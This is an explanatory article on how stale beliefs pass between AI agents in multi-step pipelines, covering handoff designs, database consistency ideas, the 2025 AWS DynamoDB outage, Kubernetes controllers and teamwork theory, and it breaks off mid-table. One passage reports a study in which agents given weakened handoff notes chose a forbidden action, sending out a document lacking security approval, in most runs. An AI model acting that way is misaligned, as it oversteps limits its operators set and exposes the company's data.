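# Stale assumptions passed between AI agents in multi-step pipelines

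## What a stale assumption is and how agents pass work on

A stale assumption is a belief that was true when an agent formed it and no longer is. For example, an AI agent working for an online shop reads in a configuration file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone later lowers the figure in the file to 50. When a customer with an order of 60 asks whether shipping is free, the agent says no. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) uses this failure in a small test project to motivate Concord, a system that repairs out-of-date readings.

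The agent correctly read 100 from the file and correctly judged that 60 is less than 100. The problem arose between those two steps, without the agent seeing it.

Here, an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model chooses a step, such as opening a file or sending an email. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. Developers also chain agents together, so that one plans, another carries out the plan, and perhaps a third reviews the outcome. One agent in the chain may read a file and a different one may answer the customer hours later.

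### Why language models hold on to old readings

A language model's information about the shop comes only from its training and its context. The context is the text that the runtime, the software around the model, gives it at each step. When the agent opens a file, the runtime adds the contents to the context, where they usually stay unchanged for later steps. Unless the runtime adds a timestamp, a figure from four seconds ago looks the same as one from four hours ago.

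Liu and colleagues describe tool results as snapshots. They call an observation stale at a given step if it is still in the context and a fresh read of the same source would return something different. They write that existing runtimes offer little support for notifying the model when this happens. When the shop's file is edited on disk, the model receives no message about the change.

The problem is worse because models take seconds to minutes to generate output. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides an agent's operation into three phases: reading, generating output, and writing the result. A database transaction protects the data it reads with a lock or a snapshot for a short, bounded time. An agent's data has no such protection during generation, and checking it again takes significant resources. In Khan's hypothetical example, a flight-booking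 agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts to draft the reservation. Meanwhile, the traveller moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent still books the 14th, even though every component has worked as designed.

Telling the model about a change does not always help. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a full history in which a value changed repeatedly and asked for the current one. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 331 of 333 wrong answers were earlier values of the same variable. Larger models handled more updates but failed on harder material. On warehouse and software-release logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both answered all 40 correctly when they saw only the final state. This failure differs from the shop's because the models had every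 update in their context. A runtime that adds a notice of the change but leaves the old value in the context therefore still relies on the model to pick the right one.

### Observations, plans and beliefs about other agents

The figure of 100 in the shop agent's context is a stale observation, and the agent can cure it by reading the file again.

A plan derived from a stale observation is harder to correct than the observation itself. Suppose that before the edit, the agent had written a plan to email the customer with the order of 60 and suggest adding goods worth 40 to qualify for free shipping. If the agent rereads the file, its observation will be current, but its plan will still be wrong. The plan does not contain the number 100, so searching it for the outdated figure would find nothing. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* by Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) examines plans that remain in use after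 their inputs have changed and pass to an agent that never saw those inputs.

An agent can also hold a stale belief about what another agent is doing or has promised. Suppose a second agent agrees to update the shipping notice on the shop's website, but its operator then moves it to other work. The first agent still expects the new notice. It can't learn of the change from the configuration file, because the change was to the second agent's instructions. Checking the website isn't enough either, because an old notice could mean that the update is late or that nobody is working on it any more. The first agent can find out only by asking or being told.

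Agents also form false beliefs in other ways, which need other remedies. An error, unlike a stale assumption, was false from the start. If an agent misreads 100 as 1,000, or invents a threshold without opening the file, watching the file for edits won't reveal the mistake.

An omission occurs when a true and relevant fact never reaches the next agent. Short summaries are a common cause. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, built 36 scenarios in fields such as scheduling and medical administration, in which one agent wrote a note for another. They scored how well the notes preserved limits on using a fact, such as "for the scheduler only", from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all kept word for word). Free-text notes without a length limit scored about 0.80. A 25-word cap lowered the score to about 0.57, while the times, names and decisions in the same notes survived almost completely.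 An agent reading a note that has lost a restriction sees an ordinary fact, with no sign that the restriction ever applied. Losses also build up along a chain. In the experiments of *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one rather than from the original record.

An agent can also receive a fact intact and misunderstand it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent that finds a security approval missing for a document about to leave the company. The note to the next agent mentions the approval only as a formality, and that agent asks to send the document. When Sun and colleagues replayed weakened notes of this kind, the receiving agent chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When they restored the full description of the obstacle to the notes, the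 agent never chose that action.

A check for out-of-date facts would catch none of these failures. The misread figure comes from the newest copy of the file, the lost restriction is not there to check, and the approval rule that the agent took for a formality has not changed. An accurate, complete note that its reader fully understands can still go stale a minute after it is written. But one kind of failure can make another worse. If a summary leaves out which file a figure came from, the next agent does not know where to look it up again, so an omission that was harmless at first makes a later change much harder to detect.

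### What a handoff carries

A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a plan, result or task to another. The most complete handoff gives the next agent the full conversation history, including tool results. That agent inherits every old reading, but it can see which file the 100 came from and open that file again. However, full histories are long, and providers charge by the length of what a model reads.

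So developers often have the first agent write a summary instead. A line like "Free shipping starts at 100" is easy to pass on and act on, but it doesn't include where the fact came from or when it was read. A reader of the summary can't tell whether someone checked the fact a minute ago or it was copied through four earlier summaries.

Agents can also leave their work in a shared store, such as a database or common folder, for the next agent to use. The next agent gets the latest copy of each entry, but an entry may be a plan based on older information. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares shared stores with systems where each agent keeps its own memory and synchronises it selectively. Without coordination, agents that share a store overwrite each other's entries and read stale ones. Agents with separate memories interfere with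 each other less, but their copies diverge. According to the paper, most real systems combine the two, with agents keeping private working notes alongside a few items shared by all.

Widely used tools give developers little of this ready-made, as their documentation shows. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes one feature of the company's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents. The SDK presents a handoff to the model as a tool it can call, with a name such as "transfer to refund agent". By default the next agent sees the entire previous conversation. The developer can filter what it sees, and one ready-made filter removes all tool calls from the history. A refund agent might then still see an earlier remark that free shipping starts at 100, but not the tool call that read the file it came from. The developer can also ask the model to supply data with the handoff, such as a reason for escalating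 a case. The guide describes no way to record which version of a file or requirement the first agent relied on.

LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, treats a handoff as a change of state. A tool sets a variable, such as the name of the active agent, and the system uses it to route the conversation. When the agents are separate components, the developer must choose which messages to pass between them. LangChain advises against passing everything, because irrelevant reasoning may confuse the receiving agent and longer histories cost more. It recommends passing only the call that triggered the handoff and an acknowledgement of it, which can include a summary of the work if the next agent needs one. This is sound advice about cost, but it leaves the next agent with very little from which to reconstruct what the first one read. Developers can define additional state, including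 versions, but the handoff pattern does not require it.

Both kits serve a developer who controls all the agents, whereas Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for agents that different organisations have built. Google published it in April 2025. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for the foundation that now hosts the protocol, Ghumare (2026) dates the final text of version 1.0 to March 2026 and counts more than 150 supporting organisations. The protocol standardises four objects: a card that describes an agent, a task, a message, and an artifact, which is what the task produced. Agents are opaque to each other under the protocol, so a client gets the card, the task's number and the states that the task passes through, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

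Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the protocol's fields. A message carries its content, its sender's role, identifiers for itself and its task, and optionally identifiers for other tasks it refers to. An artifact carries content, a name and a description. The version fields give the version of the agent and of the protocol, not of the material the agent worked from. A task's status has a timestamp, which shows when the status was recorded, not when the agent read its inputs. The content itself may be text or a link. Text is a copy made at the time of sending, whereas a link leads to whatever is at the address when the receiver follows it, so two agents can discuss "the same" document while referring to different texts.

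A2A messages, tasks and artifacts all have a free-form metadata field where two organisations could agree to put versions, but the protocol would not require anyone to fill it in or check it. A2A also gives a receiver no standard way to confirm that content arrived unaltered. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Signed but Not Safe* that the specification allows signatures on agent cards but defines no integrity fields for messages or artifacts. Clients can follow a running task by polling, by an open stream or by automatic notifications, but they learn only about the task's progress. If the requirement behind the task has changed, the client has to find that out by other means.

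### Terms from databases

Database engineers have dealt with outdated copies for decades, and much of the vocabulary for the agent remedies comes from their work. A *premise* is a fact that a plan or action relies on, such as the shipping threshold. A *version* is a number or fingerprint that changes whenever the item it labels changes. A counter might label the shop's file 7 before an edit and 8 after it. A program computes a fingerprint from the file's contents, so nobody has to keep count. If someone then restores the old text, the counter moves on to 9, but the fingerprint returns to its original value.

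The *read set* is the list of items, with their versions, that an agent read before acting. For the answer about shipping, it has one entry, the configuration file at version 7. A database can easily compile this list because every read passes through it. But an agent may pick up a fact from a file, a web page or a colleague's message, and may not record doing so. Khan's *S-Bus* (2026) reconstructs the read set from the web traffic between the agents and a shared store, so the agents need no code of their own to track reads. The list omits anything an agent learned by another route.

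An action *commits* when it takes lasting effect, such as when the reply goes out to the customer or the booking reaches the airline. Until then, a stale premise only wastes work. Afterwards it can do much more harm. A database can undo a failed transaction but, as Khan points out, a runtime cannot simply roll back a sent email or a payment.

The *owner* of an item is the one agent or store whose copy counts as current. The threshold's owner is the configuration file, not any agent's recollection of the value. Other premises have no obvious owner. For example, a requirement may appear in a ticket, a chat message and a planning document, and agents have no definite place to check it until someone decides which of them counts.

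When several agents read and write the same items, a consistency model specifies when and in what order each agent sees the others' changes. Under *strong consistency*, every read that starts after a change is complete returns the new value or a later one. Under *eventual consistency*, all copies reach the same value once changes stop, with no guarantee of how soon. Under *bounded staleness*, a read may return an old value, but never one more than a fixed time or number of versions behind. Yu and colleagues argue that nobody had formally defined consistency for the memory of multi-agent systems, where the items include plans and evidence and the dependencies between them are mostly unstated. Khan gives machine-checked definitions that assume, for simplicity, that a model always gives the same output for the same input.

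All of these models define guarantees for reads, and the shop's agent did read the current figure when it opened the file. Strong consistency would not have helped, because the figure went out of date afterwards, in a context outside the store. To catch the change, the agent or its runtime has to check with the owner just before the reply goes out and compare the file's current version with the one in the read set. This is called *validation at commit*. When one agent reads and another commits, it works only if the read set is passed along with the task, and developers have to arrange this themselves in the standard handoffs of OpenAI, LangChain and A2A.

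## Amazon's 2025 outage and other automation that trusted an old check

Validation at commit works only if little can change between the check and the action. On the night of 19 October 2025, a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, checked that its instructions were up to date, fell behind, and carried them out after newer ones had taken effect. The outage that followed lasted about 14 hours and disrupted Signal, Slack, Zoom and thousands of other websites and apps, as Gergely reported in *What caused the large AWS outage?*

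The programs involved in Amazon's 2025 outage were ordinary automation following fixed rules, not language models. But they passed plans to one another, as AI agents do, and AWS has explained in detail how one of those plans went stale.

### How an old plan removed DynamoDB's addresses

The failure began in DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and much of AWS itself depend on. Programs connect to it by name. The domain name system (DNS) translates the name into the numerical addresses of load balancers, which spread requests across the servers behind them. If DNS returns no address, programs can't connect, even if the database itself is working.

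AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components that keep these DNS records current. The Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a new plan. For each endpoint (a name that customers connect to), the plan lists which load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor applies the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor all do this work independently, in separate data-centre zones, so that updates continue if one fails.

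Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then applies the plan to each endpoint, waiting and retrying if another Enactor is updating that endpoint. This usually finishes quickly enough that the check still holds at the end.

On 19 October, one Enactor had to retry on several endpoints and fell far behind. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest to every endpoint. It then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At that moment, the slow Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been right at the start but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now active, and the endpoint lost all its addresses.

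In talk DAT453 at the company's re:Invent conference (transcribed automatically by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*), Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained why one Enactor was so slow, a question Gergely had raised about the written account. Each endpoint has a lock that only one Enactor can hold at a time. If the lock is taken, an Enactor waits and tries again later. AWS expected all three Enactors to be blocked about equally often, but this one was blocked several times in a row.

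The engineers had considered that an Enactor might apply a slightly old plan and judged this harmless because a newer plan would soon replace it. They had not anticipated a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it at once. Howard said the system would still have recovered quickly if the Enactors had been able to apply the next plan. But each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could return to it. With the active plan gone, the pointer had no target, and the code could not handle that. The pointer and the new plan were part of one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so each new plan failed too. Engineers had to repair the records by hand.

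Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about software failures, lists five mechanisms that combined to cause the outage: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback pointer. AWS had added all of them to make the system more reliable. After the outage, the engineers modelled the system in TLA+, a language for checking every state that a design can reach. They found that the original design was correct and that small later code changes had introduced the flaw, so a formal model at the design stage would not have caught it. Ordinary tests might also have missed it, since Howard thought a test could run a million times without producing the timing that triggered the flaw.

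### How the failure spread

AWS restored DynamoDB in less than three hours, but other services took much longer to recover. The times below are in Pacific time, as in AWS's account of the outage.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, 19 October | The regional endpoint loses its addresses, and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 AM, 20 October | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
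| 1:15 AM | Temporary measures reconnect some internal services |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the records; customers reconnect by 2:40 as old DNS answers expire |
| 5:28 AM | EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, regains control of all its machines in the region |
| 5:38 AM | AWS finishes switching off the Planner and Enactors in every region |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers stop load balancers from automatically removing capacity |
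| 1:50 PM | EC2 works normally again |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers turn the load balancers' automatic failover back on |

EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server, a claim that expires unless a status check renews it. The checks, made every few minutes, relied on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Existing virtual servers kept running. But EC2 does not start new ones on a machine without a lease, so customers who requested one got an insufficient-capacity error.

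When DynamoDB came back, the management software tried to renew so many leases at once that the leases timed out before it finished, and each failure added more work to the queues. The engineers had no established procedure for this, but at 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming requests and restarting parts of the software, which cleared the queues.

The next system in line, which sends network settings to new virtual servers, then had a large backlog of its own. New servers started without working connections, and the load balancers' health checks tested them before their settings had fully arrived. The checks alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers kept removing healthy machines from DNS and putting them back. The extra load slowed the health checks, so the software took even more capacity out of service.

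AWS said it would repair the flaw and add protections against wrong DNS plans before turning the Planner and Enactors back on. It would also limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, test EC2's recovery procedure, and slow incoming work based on queue length. According to Howard, the repair for the Enactors was ready by 22 October and running in every region by the 28th. The engineers used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to search logs and compare the code with the TLA+ model.

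Howard also questioned whether the system needed so many plans. Most dealt with routine changes such as added capacity, which could have waited for hours, and with fewer plans the flaw would never have surfaced. AWS could send routine changes down a slow path and keep a fast one for emergencies, but a fast path that seldom runs may not work when it is needed.

### Time of check to time of use

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks a condition and later acts as if it still holds, although it may have changed. The Enactor checked whether its plan was newer than the last one applied, but used the result much later, when it wrote to the regional endpoint.

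Testing again just before each write shortens the gap between check and write but does not close it, as Kleppmann (2016) explains in *How to do distributed locking*. A program can stop between its last check and its write. Some programming languages, for example, pause a program to free up memory, occasionally for minutes. The write can also be delayed on the way, as in an incident at the software host GitHub where the network held up messages for about 90 seconds. For an AI agent, checking again after the model has finished generating removes the longest wait, but the email or booking still goes out a moment after the check.

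A *conditional write* closes the gap between the check and the change by having the store do both. The writer sends the change with a condition, such as "only if the file is still at version 7". The store tests the condition and makes the change as one step, so no other write can come in between. This works only if the store supports it. An agent that sends an email, for example, can't make delivery depend on the current version of a file.

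A lock keeps other programs from writing while one is working. If the program holding a plain lock crashes, no other program can ever get in, so locks are usually leases, which expire. But a program can take a lease, pause until after it expires, and resume writing without detecting the expiry. By then another program may hold the lease and be writing too. Kleppmann notes that HBase, a database, once had this bug.

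His remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that rises each time a program acquires the lock. Suppose one program gets the lease with token 33 and then pauses. The lease expires, and a second program gets token 34 and writes to the store. When the first program resumes and sends a write with token 33, the store rejects the write because it has already received token 34. Neither program has to check the time or detect that its lease has expired. However, the token works only if the store records the highest one it has received and rejects any lower.

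AWS's Enactors already used a lease and a conditional write. The lock on an endpoint is a text record in Route 53 that contains the holder's name and an expiry time. Each update begins by deleting this record and creating it again. If the record no longer matches the contents specified in the update, the deletion fails and Route 53 rejects the whole update, so an Enactor that has lost its lock can't write. This protection worked as designed on 19 October, and the slow Enactor did hold the lock when it wrote. The lock check left no time gap before the write, but it couldn't stop an Enactor from applying an old plan because nothing in the update tested the plan's age.

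### The outage with a fencing token

Howard used made-up plan numbers in his talk, including 110 for the old plan and 145 for a new one. If each endpoint had kept the number of its latest plan and accepted only plans with higher numbers, the night would have gone as follows, using Howard's numbers.

1. The slow Enactor picks up plan 110. The last plan applied was 109, so the initial check passes. It then fails several times to get the lock on the regional endpoint.
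2. The second Enactor applies plan 145 to every endpoint. The regional endpoint now has the number 145.
3. The second Enactor starts the clean-up and selects plan 110 for deletion.
4. The slow Enactor gets the lock and tries to apply plan 110. Since 110 is lower than 145, the update fails.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 110. No endpoint is using it, so customers notice nothing, and the slow Enactor moves on to the newest plan.

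The number has to be attached to the plan, because a token issued with the lock, as in Kleppmann's example, would not have helped. The slow Enactor had only just acquired the lock, so it would have had the highest token even though its plan was the oldest. Kleppmann's tokens stop a writer whose lock has expired, but here the lock was valid and the plan was out of date. The same distinction applies to AI agents that take turns on a shared task, because an agent can have the current turn and still rely on outdated information it read before that turn began.

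AWS could build the rule from the method it already uses for locks. A second text record would hold the number of the latest plan. An Enactor with plan 110 would read the record, find 109, and send an update that deletes "109", writes "110" and applies the plan. If another Enactor had meanwhile changed the number to 145, the deletion would fail, and so would the rest of the update. If the first Enactor had read 145 instead of 109, it would stop immediately.

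The token would have prevented the outage, but several related dangers would remain. It compares only the order of plans, so a new plan that is wrong would still get through. For example, a Planner working from old health readings could send traffic to load balancers that have since failed, and every endpoint would accept the plan because it has the highest number. To catch this, the plan would have to include its read set, meaning the versions of the readings it was based on.

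The token also would not have fixed the code that could not handle a missing plan. If an operator had deleted the active plan by mistake, the Enactors would have got stuck in the same way. EC2's leases would have run out in any DynamoDB outage that lasted long enough.

The rule would also make it harder to deliberately return to an earlier plan. AWS keeps old plans so that operators can restore one if a new plan causes trouble, but an endpoint on plan 145 would reject plan 144. Operators would have to reissue the contents of 144 under a new number, such as 146. This is a small change, but it has to be ready before an emergency.

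### Kubernetes controllers that act on old copies

A single outage doesn't show how common such failures are. Broader evidence comes from Kubernetes, widely used open-source software that runs applications on a group of servers called a cluster. AI agents now work on these clusters too, sometimes two on the same cluster, but the programs discussed here are conventional software.

Kubernetes keeps a central record of everything in the cluster, including each pod, the basic unit of running software. Programs called controllers compare this record with what the user asked for and act on any difference. If the user wants five copies of a web server and only three exist, a controller starts two more.

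Controllers read so often that they would overload the central record if they queried it each time, so each keeps a local copy, or cache, and receives a stream of changes. Kubernetes' *How the controller-runtime Cache Actually Works* (2026) explains that controllers built with a popular toolkit read from the cache but write directly to the API server, the gateway to the central record. A controller that raises a number from three to five and then reads it back may still get three. The delay is usually milliseconds, but it has no guaranteed upper limit.

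Kubernetes offers conditional writes to guard against this. Each object has a version, and a controller can include the version it read when it sends an update. If the object has changed since then, the API server rejects the update with a conflict error. The controller then has to read the object again and make a new decision.

The version check covers only the object that the controller is updating, but the controller may have based its decision on other objects. Suppose a controller has just created two pods that are not in its cache yet. It still counts two as missing and creates two more. A new pod has no earlier version to compare, so the check can't catch the mistake.

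*Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo et al., 2022) presents Sieve, a tool that searches for such mistakes. Sieve first runs a controller under a normal workload and records how the cluster changes. It uses this record to find points where a fault might mislead the controller, and drops those where a fault could make no difference. It then repeats the workload many times, each time with a crash, a delay or a changed connection at one of the remaining points. These faults expose the controller to half-finished work or an out-of-date view of the cluster, or cause it to miss a change. Finally, Sieve compares the cluster's history with and without the fault. A controller should tolerate all of these faults, so a difference between the histories points to a bug.

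Sieve found 46 bugs in ten popular controllers, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed 35 of the bugs and fixed 22. The consequences included outages, lost data and security holes. Slides by Sun (2022) attribute 19 of the 46 bugs to stale states, more than to any other cause, and nine of the ten controllers had at least one such bug. Because Sieve creates the faults itself, these figures show possible failures, not how often the controllers failed in use.

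By October 2025 the Kubernetes developers had seen such problems in production too, according to their *PRR Exception Request for KEP-5647* (2025). The design proposal, *KEP-5647* (2025), dates from ten days before the AWS outage. It points out that operators could not tell a normal delay from a controller that had fallen dangerously far behind. Under the proposal, a controller records the version of its own last write. Before it works on the same object again, it checks whether its cache has reached that version, and if not, it tries again later. In the example above, the controller would wait until its two new pods appeared in the cache.

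Version 1.36, which Kubernetes (2026) described in April, turned on a check by default that makes four built-in pod controllers postpone work when their cache is old. It also counts how often each one does so. In August, version 1.37 extended the method to the controller that adjusts the number of pods to match demand (Kubernetes, 2026). The same release added a stricter check for some disruptive decisions. One controller uses a server's lease to judge whether the server is still alive, and an old copy of the lease can make a live server look dead. That controller now reads the lease from the API server before it acts. The API server's own cache can also be behind, so in a separate project, Kubernetes' *KEP-2340*, the server first asks the underlying store for its current version.

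These measures have drawbacks. A controller that is waiting for its cache can appear to have stopped working, and according to the proposal, a mistake in the waiting logic could make it ignore an object permanently. Live reads restore some of the load that caches were meant to remove. The changes also cover only certain built-in controllers, whereas Sieve tested controllers from outside the core project. In April the developers were still adding the method to the toolkit that many outside controllers use. Sun (2025) went further in a dissertation, building controllers that were mathematically proven correct and performed competitively with the unverified originals.

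In controllers that have it, the wait guarantees only that the cache includes the controller's own writes. The cache may still lack a change made by another program when the controller acts. A live read would usually catch that change, but according to the Kubernetes guide it does not solve the problem, because another write may be in progress at the same time. The version check on an update does not have this gap, but it protects only one object at a time.

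## Simulated helicopter teams and the duty to tell teammates

A version check can guard against out-of-date copies of stored data, such as the contents of a file, but often no store records whether a teammate is still doing its part of a job. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) lists nine breakdowns in teams of simulated helicopter pilots, several of which came from out-of-date beliefs about a teammate.

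The pilots were programs that followed hand-written rules inside a battlefield simulator for military training. In a typical mission, a company of up to eight helicopters flew to a holding point and waited while one or two scouts inspected the battle position ahead. When the scouts reported back, the others moved forward and attacked.

In one run, the only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, only the scout reached the holding point, because all the other helicopters had crashed or been shot down. It inspected the battle position and then waited for the others. One commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. A pilot also destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned a long detour to avoid it. Other failures were omissions, such as orders that never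 reached busy pilots.

Nicholas Jennings had seen the same pattern in software for managing an electricity network in northern Spain. In *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (1992), he describes agents that kept working on a goal after one of them had learned it was obsolete. Some dropped a request when more important work came up and didn't tell the agent that had made it. Others waited for results of tasks that another agent had abandoned.

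Tambe first wrote a special rule for each failure. But nobody could write the rule until the failure had happened, and larger missions kept producing new failures. Both researchers turned instead to a general theory of what team members owe each other.

### Joint commitments

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts with two drivers. One leads the other until the follower knows the way home, and each intends to do their part as long as the other does. These intentions aren't enough to keep the convoy together. Nothing in the arrangement stops the leader from speeding away after realising that they don't know where the follower lives. Even considerate drivers can get separated, because if the follower pulls over with car trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on.

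The definition can't be repaired by requiring both drivers to keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is complete or impossible. Mutual belief means that each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. If only the leader learns that the goal is impossible, the leader has to drop it before the two agree, because a rational agent can't pursue something it believes to be impossible. The definition forbids this. Letting the goal lapse whenever the drivers stop sharing it would be no better, since the convoy would break up as soon as either driver had a doubt.

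Levesque and colleagues solve this with a *weak goal*. An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it has privately learned that the matter is settled and is trying to make this known to the team. In the version that Tambe uses, a team has a joint commitment when three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that they have not yet reached the goal.
2. They mutually believe that they all want to reach it.
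3. They mutually believe that each of them has it at least as a weak goal. This lasts until they mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that they can't reach it, or that the reason for it has gone.

The duty to tell comes from the third condition. Once the follower recognises the road home, it has nothing left to pursue, and the joint commitment in the full sense is over. But the leader doesn't know this yet, so the follower must still have a weak goal, and the only kind left is to inform the leader. It therefore has to signal before turning off.

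In return, the leader can keep driving without wondering whether its effort is wasted. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) describes this as a trade: agents accept some overhead in exchange for joint work that survives certain failures and misunderstandings. The online shop's agents could use the same arrangement. The agent that had promised to update the shipping notice would have to report its reassignment before moving on, although language-model agents do not reliably keep such promises.

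Because of the duty to tell teammates, a driver who hears nothing assumes that the convoy is still on, which is wrong if the other driver has crashed. The scout on the hillside broke no duty, because it could no longer send anything. Team members therefore also have to watch each other, as Kaminka and Tambe (2000) argue. Jennings's *Commitments and conventions* likewise pairs commitments, which are pledges to act, with conventions for monitoring them as circumstances change.

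### How STEAM applies the theory

Tambe's software, STEAM, adds 283 general rules to each pilot. Before a team activity such as flying a route, the leader broadcasts a request and every member confirms. Each pilot keeps its own record of the team's mutual beliefs and can end a team activity only by updating that record, which usually means broadcasting the reason.

For example, a pilot that sees enemy tanks on the route broadcasts that the route is cancelled, along with the tanks' position and direction, instead of swerving away alone. STEAM includes these details because the designer declared that the next activity, evasion, depends on them. The other pilots then know that their plan is out of date and have the information they need for a new one.

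The designer specifies how each activity depends on its members so that the team can cope when a teammate can't report. Scouting needs both the scouts and the helicopters that wait for them, so losing either group makes it impossible. When the pilots see that a helicopter is gone, they look for a substitute that has the right abilities and no critical duty elsewhere. If they find none, they give up the mission together. With STEAM, the company could not replace its crashed scout, but it went home instead of waiting.

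This depends on seeing that a teammate has failed. In simulated football, STEAM's players often could not tell that a teammate had failed to carry out a pass, and Tambe could reuse only 38% of the rules. He reused all of them in a second helicopter task, escorting troop transports.

### Deciding whether a message is worth its cost

Broadcasting every change would slow the team down, and radio traffic is risky near an enemy. The theory requires team members to reach mutual belief, but they don't need a message for something they have all seen. STEAM therefore weighs the cost of a message against the expected cost of silence. A pilot sends the message only if

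τ × M > C

where τ is the probability that teammates don't already know the fact, M is the cost of the resulting mix-up, and C is the cost of the message. The rule follows from comparing the two choices. If ending an activity together is worth B to the team, silence is worth B − τM on average and a message is worth B − C.

Suppose that sending a message carries a penalty of 5. When the company reaches a waypoint in clear weather, there is a 10% chance that a teammate hasn't noticed, and a mix-up carries a penalty of 10. The expected penalty for silence is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the pilot says nothing. If the pilot sees enemy tanks, the chance that a teammate has missed them may also be 10%, but the penalty for a mix-up could be 200. The expected penalty for silence is then 20, so the pilot sends the message. In fog, the chance that a teammate misses the waypoint might rise to 80%, which raises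 the expected penalty to 8, so the pilot reports waypoints too.

A pilot may also be unsure whether the tanks are a threat at all. STEAM then multiplies the left side by δ, the probability that the event really does end the activity, and adds the expected cost of a false alarm to the right side:

δ × τ × M > C + (1 − δ) × N

With a 30% chance of a real threat and a false-alarm penalty N of 20, the left side is 6 and the right side is 19, so the pilot would not call off the route. It could still send a weaker warning of a possible threat, which has no false-alarm penalty but helps the team less.

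In practice STEAM used only low, medium and high values, and designers supplied the costs. Its estimates of τ were based on the assumption that pilots flying together see the same things. A pilot can therefore wrongly believe that its teammate has seen something and stay silent, so the rule for preventing stale beliefs can fail.

### Tests of both systems

Tambe compared three types of four-pilot team on the attack mission. Balanced teams used the cost rule, cautious teams always communicated, and reckless teams communicated only when a mix-up would be very costly. The six test conditions included shared radio channels, higher message costs and poor visibility.

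The balanced team completed the mission in all six, sending fewer messages when channels were shared and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team also succeeded every time but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, its simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position under normal conditions. With shared channels, it reached the battle position but was stranded there for lack of other messages.

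On the transport mission, the reckless team at first did as well as the balanced one while sending only one or two messages. When Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, only the balanced team still performed properly. Sending few messages had worked only as long as events followed the original plan. Tambe tested a small number of scenarios, but STEAM also ran in about ten large military exercises, and in benchmark runs it avoided almost all of the earlier failures.

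Jennings's system, GRATE*, extended the theory differently, by having agents commit to a shared plan as well as a shared goal (Jennings and Mamdani, 1992). This matters because a plan can go stale even when the goal hasn't changed. For example, the leader may learn that a bridge on the route has closed while the follower still needs leading home. Under this model, the leader also has to tell the follower about the closure.

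In work published between 1992 and 1995, Jennings tested three kinds of agent community on the electricity task. In the first, agents followed the joint model. In the second, they had only individual intentions, and cooperation had to emerge from their interactions. In the third, they were selfish. The thesis experiments varied the chance of failure, the delay of messages between agents and the processing power available for coordination. The failures included goals that agents could not reach or no longer had a reason to pursue, and plans that were invalid or that an agent violated. Agents with the joint model stayed well coordinated even in the most unpredictable conditions, and they had a significant advantage when the situation became complex and changed quickly.

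### Why full agreement is out of reach

Levesque and colleagues assume that a team can always reach mutual belief. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that common knowledge, the counterpart of mutual belief for knowledge, is unattainable when messages can get lost. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

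In their example, two generals on separate hills will win only if they attack together. They communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, and each further reply raises the same doubt.

A more elaborate exchange of messages doesn't help. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. It must be at least one, because the second general has to hear of the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver must attack even if the message did not arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number.

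Reliable delivery does not guarantee common knowledge. If a message arrives either immediately or after one second and has no timestamp, each further level of "I know that you know" takes another second, so the agents never get through all the levels. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a revised definition of common knowledge that can apply in changing settings where the traditional kind never arises.

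Most joint work needs less than this. Halpern and Moses describe several weaker guarantees that real systems can provide:

| What the agents can count on | What the system must provide |
|---|---|
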